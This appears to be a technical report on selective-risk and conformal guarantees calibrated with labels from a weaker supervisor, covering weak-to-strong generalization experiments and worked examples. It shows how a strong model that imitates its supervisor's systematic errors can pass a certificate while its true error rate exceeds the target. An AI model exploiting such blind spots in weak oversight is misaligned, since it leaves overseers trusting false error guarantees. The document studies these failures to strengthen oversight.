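# Selective-Risk and Conformal Guarantees When the Calibration Labels Come from a Weak Supervisor

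## Selective prediction, conformal prediction and labels from a weak supervisor

Selective prediction and conformal prediction are statistical techniques that add an error guarantee to a trained machine-learning model. A selective predictor answers some inputs and abstains on the rest to keep the error rate low among its answers. A conformal predictor returns a set of candidate labels that contains the right one with a stated probability. Neither technique depends on how the model works inside. Both use a threshold set on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training.

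Suppose a company uses a capable language model to answer chemistry questions. The model attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer, and the company wants it to reply "I don't know" whenever the confidence falls below some cutoff. To choose the cutoff, engineers take 1,000 held-out questions and have a smaller, cheaper model mark the answers right or wrong. At a cutoff of 0.9, the capable model answers 400 of the questions, and the smaller model marks 8 of those answers (2 percent) wrong. After allowing for sampling error, the company announces that at most 5 percent of the answers its customers see are wrong.

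The grader is worse at chemistry than the model it grades, so some of the 8 answers it marked wrong may be right, and some of the 392 it marked right may be wrong. The standard theorems assume that the marks are true. Here they come from a weak supervisor, meaning a person or model that labels the data but is less capable at the task than the model being judged. Its labels are called weak labels. Trusted labels, which much of the literature calls gold labels, come from a better and more expensive process, and users treat them as true. Understanding how weak labels affect a guarantee requires knowing how the guarantee works with correct labels, so for now we assume that every label Y is true.

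### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

A selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g). The first, f, is an ordinary classifier that maps an input to a label. The second, g, maps an input to 1 (answer) or 0 (abstain). Two numbers describe how the pair performs. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs the model answers, P(g(X) = 1). The selective risk is the true error rate among those answers:

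$$R(f,g) = P\big(f(X) \neq Y \mid g(X) = 1\big) = \frac{P\big(f(X) \neq Y,\ g(X)=1\big)}{P\big(g(X)=1\big)}.$$

Papers on selective classification usually call the acceptance rate "coverage". The word has a different meaning in conformal prediction, and this report uses only that meaning from here on.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced Selection with Guaranteed Risk, the procedure that most later work starts from. The user supplies a trained classifier f, a target risk r\*, a small failure probability δ and m labelled calibration examples. The procedure aims to find a selection function g that answers as many inputs as possible while keeping the probability that its selective risk exceeds r\* below δ.

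1. Rank the calibration examples by the model's confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv mostly used the largest of the class probabilities in the network's final (softmax) layer. Only the order matters, so the confidences need not be accurate as probabilities.
2. Pick a candidate threshold θ, accept every example with confidence at or above it, and count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, e.
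3. Turn the count into an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. The bound is the value b that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^{j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k},$$

which is the error rate at which e or fewer errors would turn up with probability only δ/k. Here k is the number of thresholds the search will try.

4. If b is below r\*, move to a more permissive threshold. If it is not, move to a stricter one. A binary search of this kind takes k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds.

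In the chemistry example, m is 1,000, so k is 10, and with δ = 0.05 each bound must hold at level 0.005. Eight errors among 400 accepted answers give a bound of about 4.6 percent, so the cutoff of 0.9 meets a 5 percent target. If the engineers had tested only that cutoff, they could have used the full 0.05 for it, and the bound would have been about 3.6 percent.

The bound holds because, for a fixed threshold, the accepted calibration examples are independent draws from the same population as the future inputs that the model will accept. The number of errors among them therefore follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the selective risk. A union bound then adds up the failure probabilities of the k thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch treats those thresholds as fixed in advance, although the labels at the first threshold determine which one the search tries second. A strict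 proof would apply the union bound to every threshold the search might have reached. The theorem covers the bound b that the procedure returns, which can be far from the target r\* if the confidences rank the examples badly.

They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, using a VGG-16 network trained to 93.54 percent accuracy. They split the validation set into halves of about 5,000 images, one for calibration and one for testing. With r\* at 1 percent and δ at 0.001, the network answered 78.6 percent of the images with a test error of 0.92 percent, under the returned bound of 0.99 percent. At a 5 percent target, it answered 96 percent with an error rate of 4.86 percent. The test error stayed under the bound for all six targets they tried on CIFAR-10.

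A poor confidence measure reduces the number of inputs a model can answer, but the bound remains valid. On ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax confidence with an alternative that runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and uses the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. When the network answered 60 percent of the images, its error rate was 10 percent with the softmax ranking and more than 20 percent with the alternative.

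### Split conformal prediction

When the model is unsure, a conformal predictor returns a longer list of possible labels and never abstains. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s on. The most common version, split conformal prediction, is named for keeping the training data and calibration data separate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it in four steps, for n calibration examples and a tolerated miss rate α.

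1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that says how badly the candidate label y fits the input x according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of each calibration example at its own label, sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest. Call it q̂.
4. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

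With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q̂ is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the predictor keeps every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. A four-option question with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 then gets a set of two labels.

The guarantee is that coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, is at least 1 − α. The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this condition, but it also allows some dependence between examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats exchangeability as the fundamental property that conformal prediction requires.

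Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ (a different k from the one above), and rank the new example's score at its true label among the n calibration scores. By exchangeability, this rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. The set misses the true label only if the new score is larger than q̂, which requires a rank above k. So the set contains the true label with probability at least k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only increase coverage. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so it is close to the target when n is large.

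The argument holds whatever the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score made of random noise gives valid coverage. The prediction sets are then useless random samples of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage.

### What the probabilities range over

The two guarantees sound similar but average over different things. In Selection with Guaranteed Risk, the failure probability δ refers to the draw of the calibration set. If a hundred teams each collected their own calibration set and ran the procedure with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about five to end up with a selective risk above their bound. For the other teams, the bound holds for their own deployed system, on average over the inputs it accepts. This kind of guarantee is a certificate, meaning a statement that an error rate is below a target, with a stated probability that the statement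 is false.

The conformal guarantee of 90 percent coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new inputs, so the prediction sets built from any one calibration set may cover somewhat more or less than 90 percent of future cases. If no scores are tied, coverage conditional on the calibration set follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 0.88 to 0.92, which is why they recommend about a thousand calibration examples for most purposes.

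Both guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over inputs but not necessarily for any single input or kind of input. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90 percent of people belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right label for A and never for B have 90 percent coverage. Similarly, a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time on 90 percent of the accepted inputs, and 41 percent of the time on the other 10 percent, has a selective risk of 5 percent.

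Ideally, coverage would be at least 1 − α for every value of the input, but this conditional guarantee is impossible without assumptions on the data. If the groups are known, the user can instead calibrate separately within each one and get a guarantee for each group. This requires enough calibration examples in every group and a way of telling which group a new input belongs to. For weak supervision, the most important group is the hard region, the inputs on which the supervisor is wrong much more often than elsewhere, but the user has no list of these inputs. The choice of score also affects how coverage varies across subgroups. The simple one-minus-probability score produces small sets on average but tends to miss the true label too often in hard subgroups and too seldom in easy ones. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, which adds up the probabilities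 of all the labels ranked at or above the true one and makes coverage more even across subgroups.

### Two general forms

Both procedures are special cases of wider methods. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replaced the yes-or-no event "the set misses the label" with any loss that has an upper limit B and never rises as a setting λ makes the output more cautious. The user picks the smallest λ for which

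$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where R̂ₙ(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set, and the expected loss on a new example is then at most α. The average here is again over calibration sets as well as new examples. In a tumour-segmentation test with α = 0.1, the share of tumour pixels missed averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so a fair number of individual splits came out above the target.

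Without the requirement that the loss never rises, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Selective risk fails this requirement because a stricter threshold can remove right answers faster than wrong ones, which raises the error rate among the remaining answers. Conformal risk control can instead bound the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, which never rises as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the requirement by splitting the proof into two parts. The first shows that monotone losses make the choice of threshold stable, and the second shows that stability is enough for risk control. The method can therefore use other stable ways of choosing the threshold.

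*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does not require monotonicity. The user lists candidate settings and, for each one, uses the calibration losses to compute a p-value for the null hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. The user then keeps the settings whose hypotheses are rejected after a multiple-testing correction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting kept has a true risk of at most α. For selective classification, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a simple version in which the user starts from a strict threshold, relaxes it step by step, and stops at the first one whose upper confidence bound on the risk exceeds α. If the order of testing is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data, each step can use the full δ, and a search that adapts to the labels is no longer a concern. The scan has to start at a threshold that accepts a fair number of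 examples, because with very few accepted answers the bound is above any sensible target whatever the labels are.

Some methods combine abstention with prediction sets, so that the model declines hard inputs and returns short sets for the others. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) explain in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* that a cutoff computed from the calibration inputs alone treats them differently from the new input, so the accepted examples are no longer exchangeable with it. They instead compute the cutoff from all n + 1 inputs together, which requires redoing the calculation for each new case. They also offer a variant that needs less computation because it reuses one cutoff, and it comes with a high-probability guarantee.

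### Weak-to-strong supervision

The setting in which a less capable supervisor labels data for a more capable model gets its current name from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. They were concerned that people will one day have to supervise models whose work they can't evaluate reliably, such as a million lines of complicated code. To study the problem with the models of the time, they used a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, had it label a fresh set of examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those weak labels. They also fine-tuned the strong model on true labels to provide a ceiling for comparison.

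"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures the share of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels that the strong model recovers when trained on the supervisor's labels instead. This share is 0 if the strong model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as with true labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80 percent with an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions, even when they contradicted the weak label. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

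A model can therefore become more accurate than the labels it learned from. This makes it hard to evaluate the model against its weak supervisor, because some of their disagreements are the supervisor's mistakes. But a strong model may also learn to imitate its supervisor, including its errors, and *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post, argues that imitation should eventually prevail as the capability gap grows. A section below covers the evidence on how often strong models repeat their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues add that weak models' errors depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than errors scattered evenly over the data.

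In these experiments, Burns and colleagues used the weak labels only for training. They tested every strong model against true labels, which were available because they had chosen tasks with known answers. They note that no such labels will exist for tasks beyond human evaluation. Anyone who wants a guarantee for the strong model on such tasks has to calibrate it on labels from the same kind of supervisor that trained it, possibly the same one.

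### Where the label enters

Each procedure uses the calibration labels at only one step. Selection with Guaranteed Risk uses them in step 2, where the user compares f(xᵢ) with yᵢ to count errors. The ranking and the acceptance rate depend only on the model's confidences, so the acceptance rate stays correct however bad the labels are. Split conformal prediction uses the labels to compute s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ), the score of each calibration example at its own label, and after that only sorts the scores. Conformal risk control and Learn then Test use the labels to compute the calibration losses, then calculate the averages and p-values from those losses.

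If a weak label replaces the true one at that step, the proofs still hold, but their conclusions are about the weak label. The chemistry company has a valid certificate for its proxy risk, which is the rate at which the model disagrees with the grader on the questions it answers. The next section discusses how far that rate can be from the selective risk. For conformal sets, the coverage guarantee applies to the label the supervisor would have given.

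Published methods tend to settle this with an assumption about the calibration set. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) select machine-generated labels so that the expected share of wrong ones among those selected stays under a target. They compare the model's uncertainty on each new item with its uncertainty on the calibration items it got wrong, and the calibration labels determine which items those are. On a set of hard mathematics problems with a 5 percent target, 4.72 percent of the selected labels were wrong, against 11.32 percent for a competing method. The calibration labels come from human annotators and are treated as ground truth, which Huang and colleagues justify by saying that a small labelled set is affordable. This assumption is harmless for competition mathematics with known answers, but not where the annotators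 are less reliable than the model, because they will then mark some of its correct answers as wrong.

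## What a selective-risk certificate bounds when the supervisor is wrong

A model can look worse than it is if the supervisor marks right answers wrong, or better if it passes wrong ones. In the chemistry example, the grader marked 8 of the 400 answers wrong. Suppose that 5 of those 8 were right, and that 25 of the 392 answers it passed were wrong. The model then made 8 − 5 + 25 = 28 errors, or 7 percent, although the company promised its customers at most 5 percent. The 4.6 percent bound still holds for the proxy risk, but not for the selective risk.

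Automatic grading raises the same problem. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model judges other models' answers and abstains when its uncertainty is too high. The "ground truth" for calibration can come from human annotators or from an automatic function that compares each answer with a reference answer and applies a cutoff. If it comes from the function, the certificate bounds disagreement with that function. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of systems that read dental X-rays, draws the same distinction. Expert labels of the X-rays that a system reads are an adequate reference for the claim that it finds what experts see on an X-ray, but not for the claim that it detects the disease.

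### The gap between proxy risk and selective risk

Let Ỹ be the weak label and Y the true label. Each input that the model answers falls into one of five cases.

| Case | Model | Supervisor | Same answer? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | yes | |
| Model's own error | wrong | right | no | M |
| Unrewarded correction | right | wrong | no | U |
| Shared error | wrong | wrong | yes | S |
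| Both wrong in different ways | wrong | wrong | no | D |

The selective risk R adds up the cases in which the model is wrong. The proxy risk R̃ adds up the cases in which the two answers differ:

$$R = S + M + D, \qquad \tilde R = U + M + D.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$R - \tilde R = S - U.$$

The model's rate of disagreement with the supervisor's labels and its true error rate both include cases where only the model is wrong and cases where the model and the label are wrong in different ways, so these cases cancel when the two rates are compared. The rates differ because of shared errors, where the model matches a wrong label, and unrewarded corrections, where the model is right and the label is wrong. The certificate is too optimistic when shared errors are more common and too pessimistic when unrewarded corrections are. If the supervisor only marks answers right or wrong,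 a wrong answer it passes counts as a shared error and a right answer it fails counts as an unrewarded correction.

With two possible labels, D is zero, because two wrong answers must be the same. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived an equivalent formula for this case: two classifiers' agreement rate is one, minus the sum of their error rates, plus twice the rate at which both are wrong. They used it to estimate error rates without true labels. The estimates are exact for three classifiers that are better than chance and make independent errors, but they note that errors are not independent in most practical applications.

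The supervisor's error rate on the answered inputs is ε = S + U + D. Since S and U are both parts of ε, R and R̃ differ by at most ε. They differ by exactly ε only if all of the supervisor's mistakes are shared errors or all are unrewarded corrections. A certificate on weak labels therefore still limits true error when the supervisor is rarely wrong on those inputs. If the proxy risk is at most 4 percent and the supervisor errs on at most 1 percent of the answered inputs, the selective risk is at most 5 percent.

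Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, give an example in which the supervisor is less reliable than the model. A spam filter has a true error rate of 0.5 percent, and 6 percent of the labels are wrong. The measured error rate is 6.5 percent if the filter and the labels share no errors, and 5.5 percent if the labels share every filter error. A filter with twice the true error rate would have a measured error rate between 5 and 7 percent, so the worse filter may appear more accurate. They cite studies in which people misclassified 3 to 7 percent of messages, while the best filters misclassified less than 0.5 percent of a carefully labelled collection.

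The relevant ε is the supervisor's error rate on the answered inputs, which can be well above its average. If a grader is wrong on 4 percent of all questions and the model answers 40 percent of them, the grader could be wrong on as many as 10 percent of the answered ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) bounds this kind of rate with a small set of trusted labels. The method gives each weak label a trust score, counts the wrong labels among those that score above a threshold, and adds a margin for sampling error. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the result is an upper bound on the true share of wrong labels with probability at least 1 − δ. The method selects weak labels for training, but the same count on the answered inputs would bound ε. Adding that bound to the one on proxy risk is a worst-case adjustment, which a later section discusses.

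A perfect model has R = 0 and disagrees with the supervisor exactly where the supervisor is wrong, so its proxy risk is ε. If ε is above the target, a perfect model can't get a certificate without abstaining. Theorists of weak-to-strong generalization read the same disagreement as a good sign. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, describe how much a strong model improves on its supervisor in terms of the misfit between the two models' predictions. Their work extends an earlier result on regression to classification tasks, under conditions on the class of strong models. The five cases lead to a similar relation for error rates. The model's improvement over its supervisor is

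$$\varepsilon - R = U - M = \tilde R - 2M - D,$$

so for a model that makes few mistakes when the supervisor is right, and few that differ from the supervisor's, the proxy risk is almost entirely improvement.

### Two models and one supervisor

In this invented example, the labels are binary, and 80 percent of the inputs are easy and 20 percent are hard. The supervisor is wrong on 1 percent of the easy inputs and 40 percent of the hard ones. Two models perform identically on easy inputs, but on hard inputs the imitator has learned most of the supervisor's mistakes, while the corrector avoids nearly all of them. Both models answer every input, and all figures are percentages of the inputs in the column.

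| | Easy, either model | Hard, imitator | Hard, corrector | All, imitator | All, corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 0.5 | 36 | 2 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| Unrewarded corrections | 0.5 | 4 | 38 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Model's own errors | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Proxy risk | 1.0 | 6 | 41 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| True risk | 1.0 | 38 | 5 | 8.4 | 1.8 |

The imitator is wrong more than four times as often as the corrector, but its proxy risk is less than a quarter of the corrector's. If the user runs Selection with Guaranteed Risk with a 5 percent target, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration examples, the imitator disagrees with about 20 of the labels. This gives a bound of about 3.4 percent, so the procedure lets the imitator answer every input. The certificate should be false in at most 5 percent of draws of the calibration set, but it is false in almost every draw. More weak labels would bring the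 bound closer to the proxy risk of 2.0 percent and further from the true risk of 8.4 percent.

The corrector has to abstain, although its true risk is well under the target. How much it abstains depends on its confidence scores. If it is more confident on every easy input than on any hard one, and its confidence doesn't predict which hard inputs produce disagreements, it could answer fewer than half of the hard inputs even with an unlimited calibration set. It would then abstain on at least 11 percent of all inputs, even though 95 percent of its answers on those inputs are right.

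Calibrating separately on the hard inputs would not fix the certificate, even if the user knew which inputs were hard. The imitator's proxy risk on them is 6 percent, so with enough data it would pass a 10 percent target there while being wrong 38 percent of the time.

Medical statisticians face this problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* works through a case in which the reference test finds only half of the patients who have the disease. A new test that finds 80 percent of them appears to find 80 percent if its misses are independent of the reference test's misses. If the two tests' misses have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick, the new test appears to find 96 percent, because the reference test also misses most of the patients it misses. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis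 of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons between two tests. When it measured the difference in accuracy directly, it found strong bias only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not, which is much the same way the imitator and the corrector differ.

A model trained on the supervisor's labels can easily learn to imitate the supervisor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, estimated a classifier's accuracy by comparing it with a second "check" model. The method requires the check model to agree with the classifier where the classifier is right and disagree where it is wrong. They found the first condition easy to satisfy in practice, since both models learn from the same data. The second often fails because the check model makes similar mistakes, and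 the estimated accuracy is then too high. They therefore replaced the single check model with an ensemble trained to disagree with the classifier on inputs they already suspected it had misclassified.

*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which the training and validation data contained the same systematic labelling errors. The models still seemed to perform well with up to 25 percent of the labels wrong. The imitator is in the same situation, though a model with more knowledge from other sources might resist the errors better.

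### Why random label errors are harmless to safety

Now suppose that the supervisor's mistakes have nothing to do with the input or with the model's answer. Each binary label is wrong with the same probability η, as if someone had flipped it at random. A right answer then disagrees with its label with probability η, and a wrong answer disagrees with probability 1 − η, so

$$\tilde R = (1-R)\,\eta + R\,(1-\eta) = R + \eta\,(1-2R).$$

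When R is below one half, the proxy risk is higher than the selective risk, so a certificate for the proxy risk also holds for the selective risk. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) derives an expression of the same form for the expected disagreement between a prediction and a noisy label.

If the supervisor in the two-region example made mistakes at the same 8.8 percent rate but at random, the imitator's proxy risk would be 15.7 percent and the corrector's 10.3 percent. The corrector, which is the better model, would then have the lower proxy risk, but neither model could answer everything and still meet a 5 percent target.

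In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) assumed a known mislabelling rate and a labeller whose errors are independent of the classifier's. They calculated how many noisy test examples are worth as much as one correctly labelled example, and found that the number can be surprisingly low. They also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate that don't require independence, but Cormack and Kołcz describe these bounds as wide. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* notes that users often can't assume independence, especially when the classifier and the reference rely on the same phenomenon or process.

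Random errors are easy to simulate, so researchers use them to test how methods cope with bad labels. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent test. Its method sets a separate confidence threshold for each group in a hierarchy, such as all questions, one subject, or the difficult questions within a subject, and tightens each bound so that all of them hold at once. Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested it on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with a target risk of 10 percent and δ = 0.05. In each of 500 trials, they randomly split the questions into a calibration half and a test half.

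In the noise experiment, Salem and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the calibration labels for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The second column below follows from the formula above, assuming a flip changes "right" to "wrong" or the reverse. The other columns are their measurements.

| Flip rate | Highest true risk compatible with the target | Mean acceptance rate | Mean selective risk | Trials over the target |
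|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 0.849 | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.830 | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 0.566 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.085 | 0.2% | 0% |

With a flip rate of 10 percent, even perfect answers would have a proxy risk of 10 percent, which leaves no room for sampling error. The model can answer only when the calibration half contains unusually few disagreements, and on average it answers 8.5 percent of the questions.

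The row without noise matches the results that Salem and colleagues report elsewhere for a single global threshold. Their hierarchical method had an acceptance rate of 0.478 and no trials over the target, so they seem to have run the noise test with the global threshold instead. They attribute the 11 percent of trials over the target to the small calibration set, but the bound they use is valid at any sample size, so other causes seem more likely. They choose the largest passing threshold from a grid of 100 without correcting for the search, and they count violations on a test half whose measured error rate also fluctuates.

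Salem and colleagues conclude that label noise makes the method more cautious but not less safe, which they consider valuable in high-stakes uses where label quality is uncertain. But their experiment flips labels at random, which fixes the direction of the gap in advance. Random flips produce shared errors at the rate ηR and unrewarded corrections at the rate η(1 − R). At a selective risk of 7 percent, there are about 13 unrewarded corrections for each shared error, whatever the value of η. The experiment measures how many answers the model loses to noise, but it doesn't test whether a supervisor with systematic errors would make the certificate false.

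A small change to the experiment would reverse the result. Qwen3-4B was wrong on 12.6 percent of questions when it answered all of them. Suppose the calibration labels repeated the model's wrong answer on half of the questions it got wrong and were correct everywhere else. Then 6.3 percent of the labels would be wrong, fewer than in the last row of the table. The proxy risk would also be 6.3 percent, and with 586 calibration questions its upper bound would typically be a little over 8 percent. Because that is below the 10 percent target, the model would be allowed to answer every question, even though its true risk would be 12.6 percent.

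Real labelling mistakes cluster on particular inputs. Cormack and Kołcz compared two sets of labels that visitors to a website had given to the same 80,476 emails. Each set disagreed with the careful reference labels on just under 7 percent of the messages. If those disagreements had been independent, both sets would have contradicted the reference on about 380 messages, but they did so on 1,467. Some of these may be mistakes in the reference labels, but probably too few to explain the difference.

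Language models' mistakes also follow a pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) had a model from a different family relabel 1,065 held-out items, and it disagreed with the original label on 37 of them. In 18 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice items, it picked the one option that the researchers had designated as easiest to confuse with the original label. Picking at random among the wrong options would have selected that option 27 percent of the time. The researchers estimate that confusions of this kind in 3.5 percent of the training labels lower the trained model's accuracy by 1.3 points, while the same amount of evenly spread noise lowers it by 0.1 points.

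Other work on training labels supports this. Cormack and Kołcz cite an earlier study in which natural label errors damaged spam filters more than synthetic ones, and a classifier that handled synthetic noise well did only moderately well on natural noise. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) found that systematic errors did more harm than random ones to models that outline structures in heart ultrasound images. Damage in training is a different problem from a false certificate, but these results give little reason to expect that a method that tolerates random label flips will also tolerate a real supervisor's errors.

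### How the threshold search favours agreement

So far the set of answered inputs has been fixed, but in practice the user chooses it using the weak labels. In the version of Selection with Guaranteed Risk that Huang and colleagues describe, the search starts at high confidence and lowers the threshold, admitting another band of inputs each time. A band where the model mostly repeats the supervisor's errors adds few disagreements, so the bound stays low and the search can continue. If the model instead corrects many of the supervisor's errors, the disagreements raise the bound, and the search may have to stop before admitting that band. The procedure therefore tends to keep inputs on which the model and the supervisor agree, whether or not they are right.

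The union bound protects only against thresholds that look good by chance in a particular sample. It doesn't protect against a band of scores where the model and the supervisor make the same errors, because that band looks good in every sample.

The model's confidence can strengthen the effect. If the model learned from the supervisor's labels, its confidence may mostly reflect how likely the supervisor is to give the same answer. The model will then be confident on hard inputs where it has learned to copy the supervisor's predictable mistakes.

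In the extreme case, the confidence ranks every agreement with the supervisor above every disagreement. A strict enough threshold then removes all disagreements and reduces the proxy risk to zero. In the two-region example, the imitator would still answer 98 percent of the inputs, and its true risk would fall only from 8.4 to 7.8 percent, because it shares all of its remaining errors with the supervisor. The corrector would answer 91 percent of the inputs with a true risk of 0.9 percent, but eight out of nine of the answers it withheld would be right.

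When the proxy risk is zero, the model and the supervisor give identical answers on every accepted input, so the selective risk equals the supervisor's error rate on those inputs. Lowering the target can't bring the true risk below that rate unless the stricter threshold happens to remove inputs on which the supervisor is wrong. A user who lowers the target from 5 percent to 1 percent because they doubt the labels may lose many correct answers and gain little safety.

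A strong model may instead draw its confidence from knowledge that the supervisor lacks, and so be most confident in some correct answers that the supervisor marks wrong. These answers then rank near the top, where the search begins. Suppose the search starts with the 200 most confident calibration examples and 30 of them are such answers. The model then disagrees with at least 15 percent of those labels, so with a 5 percent target the step-by-step version of Learn then Test stops immediately, even if all 200 answers are right. A later section covers how to correct for label noise in methods that control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of wrong outputs among those selected.

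## How often strong models repeat their supervisors' mistakes

Whether a weak-label certificate is too lenient or too strict depends on the balance between the errors a model shares with its supervisor and the corrections it gets no credit for. That balance depends heavily on whether the model learned from the supervisor's labels, so we learn different things from measuring students trained on those labels than from measuring models built by separate companies.

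### Imitation in the first experiments

The first large set of measurements comes from the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, who turned 22 language benchmarks into balanced yes-or-no tasks. They measured how often the strong model (the student) gave the same answer as its supervisor on test inputs, separately for those the supervisor got right and those it got wrong.

Students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with the supervisor on more inputs than the supervisor labeled correctly. If a supervisor is right on 70 percent of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10 percent.

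Comparing a student's agreement with its supervisor to the student's accuracy also shows whether a certificate calibrated on the supervisor's labels is too lenient or too strict. For a model that answers every input, agreement is one minus the proxy risk and accuracy is one minus the true risk, so the certificate is too lenient whenever agreement exceeds accuracy. Burns and colleagues mention only a few settings in which agreement fell below accuracy, all of which used the extra training term that rewards confident predictions. In most of the other settings, such a certificate would probably have been too lenient.

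Students imitated their supervisors more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping when this accuracy peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end. It also recovered 10 points more than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked, so weak labels are a poor guide to when copying has begun. Burns and colleagues expect that ordinary training on unlimited data would produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor.

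Their remedy was the extra training term, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss. The student minimises

$$L = (1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \tilde f(x)\big) + w\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy (the usual loss for training classifiers), f(x) is the student's predicted probability, f̃(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The second part pushes the student further towards the answer it already favours. For the largest students, the weight w rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

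The confidence loss lowered students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly because the students copied fewer mistakes. It helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor, and did a little worse than ordinary training when the student was only slightly larger. Consistent with this, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that students gain more over their supervisors when their predictions are less spread out over the possible labels.

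Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit them. We would expect the opposite if imitation increased with the capability gap. But Burns and colleagues warn that the trend may not last. Their students had little reason to have learned how a small language model errs, whereas a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting a human supervisor's mistakes.

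### Errors that are easy to copy

To test this concern, Burns and colleagues varied how predictable the supervisor's errors were. In one experiment, supervisor and student were both linear classifiers that read the internal features of the same language model. The supervisor saw only some of those features, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The student improved little on the supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right. When Burns and colleagues instead trained the student on true labels, randomly flipped to match the supervisor's accuracy, it became much more accurate than its labels.

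A third version added random flips to the limited supervisor's labels. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's accuracy without the flips, because the student had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This suggests that learning from weak labels can remove the errors that make a certificate too strict and leave those that make it too lenient.

Another experiment made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's opinion to every prompt. Ordinary training recovered 0.2 percent of the performance gap on average, compared with about 20 percent on the original tasks. The confidence loss recovered 4.6 percent, compared with about 80 percent, so it offers little protection if the supervisor's opinion is easy to find in the input.

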